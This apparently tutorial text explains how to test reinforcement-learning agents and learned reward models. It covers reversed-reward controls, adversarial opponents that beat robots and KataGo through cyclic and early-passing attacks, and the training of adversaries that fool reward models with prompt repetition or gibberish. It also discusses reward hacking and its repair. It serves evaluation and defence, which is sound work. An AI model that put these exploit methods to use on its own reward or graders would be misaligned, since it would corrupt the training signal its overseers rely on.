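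According to the paper, reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Taken literally, reversing both signs gives −r + β KL, which rewards the model for moving away from natural language. However, the model kept writing fluent text, and the paper describes it as still regularised towards natural language. Most likely, the bug reversed the whole objective and then reversed the penalty again, which gives −r − β KL.

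The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the story's opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest giving raters a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

The accident shows that this reward had a strong influence, and why a tester should reverse only the reward and not the penalty. If the tester reverses both, the model may write gibberish, which would score badly under the true reward but reveal nothing about what the learned reward had taught it.

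The strength of the penalty matters as well. The paper gives a formula for the optimal policy under the original objective, and reversing the reward turns it into

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) e^(−r(y)/β)

where ρ(y) is the original model's probability of writing y. Suppose the original model writes explicit text once in 1,000 stories, and this text has a reward of −5 while everything else has 0. With β = 0.5, the reversed model writes explicit text 96% of the time. With β = 5, it does so 0.3% of the time. A strong penalty can therefore make a reversed reward look harmless, because it keeps the policy near the original model. The tester should report how far each version moved from its starting point and repeat the reversed run with a weaker penalty.

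### Ruling out other explanations

Training often combines several reward terms, and a tester may reverse only one of them. Suppose a game gives 1 point for winning, and a dense reward adds at most 0.1 points over the whole game. Reversing the dense reward can't make losing score higher than winning, so the agent will probably still learn to win. That result would show that the dense reward is small, but not that the agent ignores rewards. To test the whole reward function, the tester must reverse every term, including any bonus for staying alive. In Connect Four, the reversed agents still earned a reward for winning, so their win rate of 2.8% isn't an estimate of the lowest possible return.

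Sometimes the reward never reaches the agent. In another part of *LocusRL*, a language model scored Connect Four moves in advance, and the training code looked up the scores. It found a score for only 34% of the moves it looked up for one type of agent and 43% for another. Reversing the scores would have changed nothing for moves without a score.

Luan and colleagues also found that some of their training didn't work as described. It was supposed to push the agent away from moves that led to bad results, but from the logs it appears that it always pushed the agent towards a teacher's moves, and that the reward affected only how hard. An agent trained this way could do well on a reversed reward because it would still be copying the teacher. Before running the experiment, a tester should check on a few examples that flipping the reward also flips the direction of the update.

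Too few seeds can make a reward look helpful or harmful by chance. When Luan and colleagues added the stored scores to the training of a language-model player, the scores appeared to lower its win rate by 5.6 points in the first three seeds. The entire difference came from one seed, in which the same game had repeated ten times. In seven more seeds, the effect ranged from −17.2 to +16.7 points and averaged −0.2. The number of seeds therefore matters more than the number of games. If a reward has no effect, the results from three seeds will still all be in the same direction a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% of the time for six seeds.

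For language models, the test questions should be newer than the training data. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME has 30 questions a year, so 4.5 points is between one and two questions.

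The starting score also needs checking. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant passage of placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training, almost as much as random rewards added. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did. A tester should therefore find a good prompt for the starting model before measuring what training adds. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random or otherwise uninformative reward as a control.

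## How to train adversaries against an agent or a learned reward model

An agent trained on a correct reward function can do well in ordinary tests and still fail in situations its training never covered. Similarly, a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, can match people's ratings of ordinary answers and still give nonsense a high score. A tester can look for either kind of failure by training a second policy, called an adversary, which chooses an opponent's moves when testing an agent and the outputs to be scored when testing a reward model.

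### Training an opponent against a fixed agent

The tester freezes the trained agent, known as the victim, and trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. Since the victim no longer changes, the opponent can treat it as part of the environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that this turns a two-player game into an ordinary MDP with the transition function

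T_adv(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), where the victim draws a_v from its policy π_v in state s

Here a is the adversary's action and a_v is the victim's. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. In a very small game, the exact methods can find the worst opponent for the victim.

The victim's return against a trained adversary is an upper estimate of its worst-case return against opponents of that class, because a better adversary might lower it further. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and the adversary wins 97% of games, the victim's worst-case return is at most about 0.03. Researchers often report this as a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent earns against the victim than it could against perfect play.

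Negating the victim's reward works best in zero-sum games. On a road, almost any driver can force a collision, so even an ideal driving policy has a terrible worst case. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) therefore uses a KL limit to keep the adversary close to realistic traffic. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to some possible partner, which rules out pure sabotage.

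Training on the negated reward can also produce a weak adversary. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, rewards its adversary for lowering the victim's return and adds a separate reward for causing safety failures.

### Robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against agents that another team had trained for contests between two simulated robots. The agents had practised against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps and received a reward only at the end of a contest.

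In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of contests, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

Blockers that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of the time, so the runner wasn't losing to the adversary simply because it was an unusual opponent. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, which shows that the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw. With the position hidden, the runner lost more often to the normal blocker.

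Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner. The attack was less successful in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and won 88% of contests against one victim but only 62% and 45% against two others.

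### A superhuman Go program

The robots played below human level, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. To test this, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learns by playing against itself and usually searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

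The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but couldn't read its weights. An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so it first played early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

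They repeated the attack on this defended version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo, this cyclic attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, a search that can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

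Both adversaries lose to amateurs, so they don't beat KataGo by being better at Go. A Go expert on the team learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. After further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

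In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tried two more defences. One was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds a representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might evaluate large groups of stones poorly.

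| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
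| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

None of the defences stopped newly trained adversaries. After nine rounds, the victim usually beat every earlier adversary, but a new one defeated it with less than 5% of the victim's computing power. To a human player, the cyclic attacks look much the same and are about equally easy to stop, but the networks seem to learn a defence against each version without learning the general idea. Since the vision transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces itself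 may never explore such positions.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. An attack that works well against a victim that searches little may rarely succeed when the victim searches more, as the 4% in the table shows. Training against a known attack also takes relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

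### Where matters stand in 2026

Wang and colleagues suggested that training against a population of opponents, called league training, might make agents more robust. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league-trained agents in a two-player game. Newly trained exploiters succeeded about 94% of the time against these agents and 90% to 96% of the time against agents trained without a league.

A result from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, is more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of Solly, a program that learns by a method designed to approach unexploitable play. In a three-player game far smaller than Go, the exploiter's average winnings fell to about 0.25 units against the later versions. The paper calls this a lower bound, since a better exploiter might win more.

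KataGo's developers announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, nearly two years after the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The announcements don't mention cyclic attacks. The published ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so they wouldn't reveal a weakness that all the networks share, and they don't show whether a new adversary would beat the latest versions.

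### Training a policy to fool a reward model

A reward model has no moves to make, so the adversary attacks it by writing answers. It looks for answers that the model scores highly and a better judge scores low. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their method Adv-RM. It uses the target model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, with both sets of scores adjusted to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a prompt x and an answer y, the adversary receives

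R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. C is a penalty for falling short of it. (The appendix gives C as −25, but the formula needs +25, since subtracting a negative number would reward failure.)

Suppose T(x) is 0 and λ is 10. An answer that scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ gives the adversary a reward of 21. An answer that scores 1 on both gives −9, and one that scores −1 on R₁ gives −26. The adversary therefore learns to write answers that score high on R₁ and very low on R₂. In a simulated test, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with the full method, 16% of the time with equal weights on the two models, and never without the threshold.

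During training, disagreement between the reward models is only indirect evidence that an answer is bad. In the simulation, its correlation with true quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the adversary's answers. Bukharin and colleagues therefore keep only answers whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.

They then ask separate judges to compare each adversarial answer with another answer to the same prompt. An attack succeeds if the reward model prefers the adversarial answer and the judge prefers the other one. They tested three leading reward models with four human annotators and two language models:

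| Reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model could give high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron sometimes rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron 340B sometimes rewarded text with no punctuation.

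*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trains an adversary whose answers are gibberish. The adversary writes text, and a fixed substitution replaces each token with another. Before training, about 1% of these answers scored higher than reference answers from GPT-5. By the end of training, all of them did. Their average score rose from −18 to 44, while the GPT-5 answers averaged 17.

### Repairing the reward model

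Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the reward model's training data. They paired each one with an ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They then trained a new reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

Language models trained on the repaired reward kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. In the simulated test, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial answers made the results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar to one another. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

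*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarial training helped. Language-model judges preferred policies trained on the more robust reward models, and these policies tended to stay closer to their starting point. Increasing adversarial training beyond a medium amount gave no significant further improvement.

### Telling a weak policy from a wrong reward

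When an adversary exposes a failure, the tester needs to know whether to fix the policy or the reward function. Four steps can separate the two:

1. Record the failing behaviour and the situation in which it happened.
2. Ask a judge who doesn't rely on the reward function whether the behaviour is bad.
3. Find a better behaviour that was possible in the same situation.
4. Score both behaviours under the exact reward function that the agent trained on.

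If the reward function scores the agent's failing behaviour lower than a better available behaviour, the specification is sound in that case and the policy is weak. If it scores the failing behaviour at least as high, the specification is wrong. If no better behaviour was available, the opponent may have been too strong, and the failure doesn't reveal a fault in the specification or the policy.

The tester should compare total returns instead of rewards for single steps. In the earlier grid example, entering a pit worth 5 points was a fault in the policy, because a better route had a higher return.

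KataGo's cyclic losses are also a policy fault. Its reward depends on winning, so a game lost through the capture of a ring of stones already scores low. Amateurs can beat the same adversary, so better play was possible. Rewriting the reward wouldn't help, but training on more varied positions might. KataGo's 99% confidence is the agent's own prediction, while the reward comes from the final result, so the confidence doesn't change the diagnosis.

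The Skywork reward model has a specification fault. It can score a response that repeats the prompt above an ordinary answer, and the human annotators disagreed with its preference in every adversarial pair they judged. A policy that learned to repeat prompts would be correctly maximising its reward, and longer training would make it repeat them more reliably, so the reward model needs fixing first.

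The early-passing attack is harder to classify. KataGo trained under computer Go rules, which count every stone left on the board. Passing early lost the game under those rules, so the fault was in the policy. Human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would probably have won under that convention. If its designers wanted it to follow the human convention, passing was acceptable and the reward function scored it too low. The tester therefore has to decide which rules represent the true reward before attributing the fault to the policy or the reward function.

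### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find an exploit may only mean that the search was poor. In the simulated test by Bukharin and colleagues, an attack that replaced words with synonyms never met the stricter standard for success, which required a very low true score. Against the same reward model, Adv-RM met it for every test prompt. In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that three of their nine victims seemed fairly robust against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the final adversary could beat all nine.

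Playing more games against one adversary doesn't solve this. If an adversary loses all 50 games, we can be 95% confident that its true win rate is below about 6%, but a different adversary could still win easily. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three adversaries with different methods and reports the highest exploitability that any of them finds. In its experiments, the other two came within 6% of the best. This agreement is reassuring, though all three could have missed the same weakness.

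Testers can also search for difficult situations directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does this without training an adversary and so needs much less computation. Whatever the method, testers should report how much computing power the search used, what access it had to the victim, and how much the victim itself searched.

### Exploits that ordinary training would never reach

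A real exploit can still have little effect on an ordinary training run. Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. According to the human judges, these policies fooled the three reward models only 18% to 24% of the time. In the simulated test, many of the policies' answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

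A KL penalty can make a distant exploit even less likely. With the reward's sign restored, the formula from the 2019 sign error multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then normalises. Suppose gibberish scores 26 points more than ordinary answers, roughly the gap in the gibberish experiment, and the starting model writes it with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. At β = 0.1, its probability rises to only about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. Gibberish becomes more likely than ordinary answers once β falls below about 0.038. Even then, a real training run might never produce any gibberish to reinforce.

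If somebody is looking for exploits, it is less reassuring that they lie far from ordinary use. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people used KataGo for years without discovering the cyclic attack. After a trained adversary found it, human players learned to use it too.

### When the better judge is wrong

People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the Llama-Nemotron reward model, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. A tester who relied only on Llama 405B would have thought the reward model much safer than it was. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers can also fool language-model judges.

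The second reward model can also be wrong. If it shares a weakness with the target, both will give a bad answer a high score and the adversary won't be rewarded for writing it. If only the second model is wrong, the adversary may produce good answers that look like exploits. When people checked attacks on Nemotron 340B, they didn't confirm about a fifth of them, although some of those pairs may have been ties. At that rate, up to 200 of 1,000 automatically labelled answers could have the wrong label. Having people check a random sample would reveal the problem before it affects the repaired model.

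A judge's errors can also distort the tester's measurement of how well the repair worked. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-Nemotron to define true quality in their simulation, and as one of three judges of the policies trained on real data. Their attack had fooled this model in 83% of the pairs that people judged. A higher score from Llama-Nemotron is weak evidence that people would prefer the new policy, so a tester should also ask people to compare the old and new policies' answers without knowing which is which.
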